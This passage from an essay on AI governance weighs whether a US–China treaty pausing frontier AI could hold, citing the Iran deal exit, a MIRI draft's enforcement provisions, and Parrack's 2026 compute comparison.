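Sceptics can accept everything above and still doubt that a treaty would hold. Later punishment can't deter a state that expects cheating to give it a permanent lead. Even good measurement may not keep countries in an agreement. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreed limits. A government that gives up its lead under a treaty may not be able to recover it if the other side leaves.

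The MIRI draft estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would lose its effect within a couple of years. It therefore provides for independent American and Chinese verification, export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt forbidden projects. It acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist.

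Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down without a treaty because it has about nine times as much AI computing as China. If American companies used 15% of their computing for research and China used all of its own, the American companies would still have 35% more in total. But if three American companies split that research computing equally and China pooled its computing, each company would have less than half as much as the Chinese project. Parrack considers this objection and the possibility that export controls fail. The comparison also leaves out theft of American methods, which could let China progress faster than its own computing allows.

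These designs would require much more than states had agreed to by 2025. Scholefield and colleagues found that year that many international AI initiatives relied on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. Rivals cannot check each other's compliance with a principle that sets no threshold.
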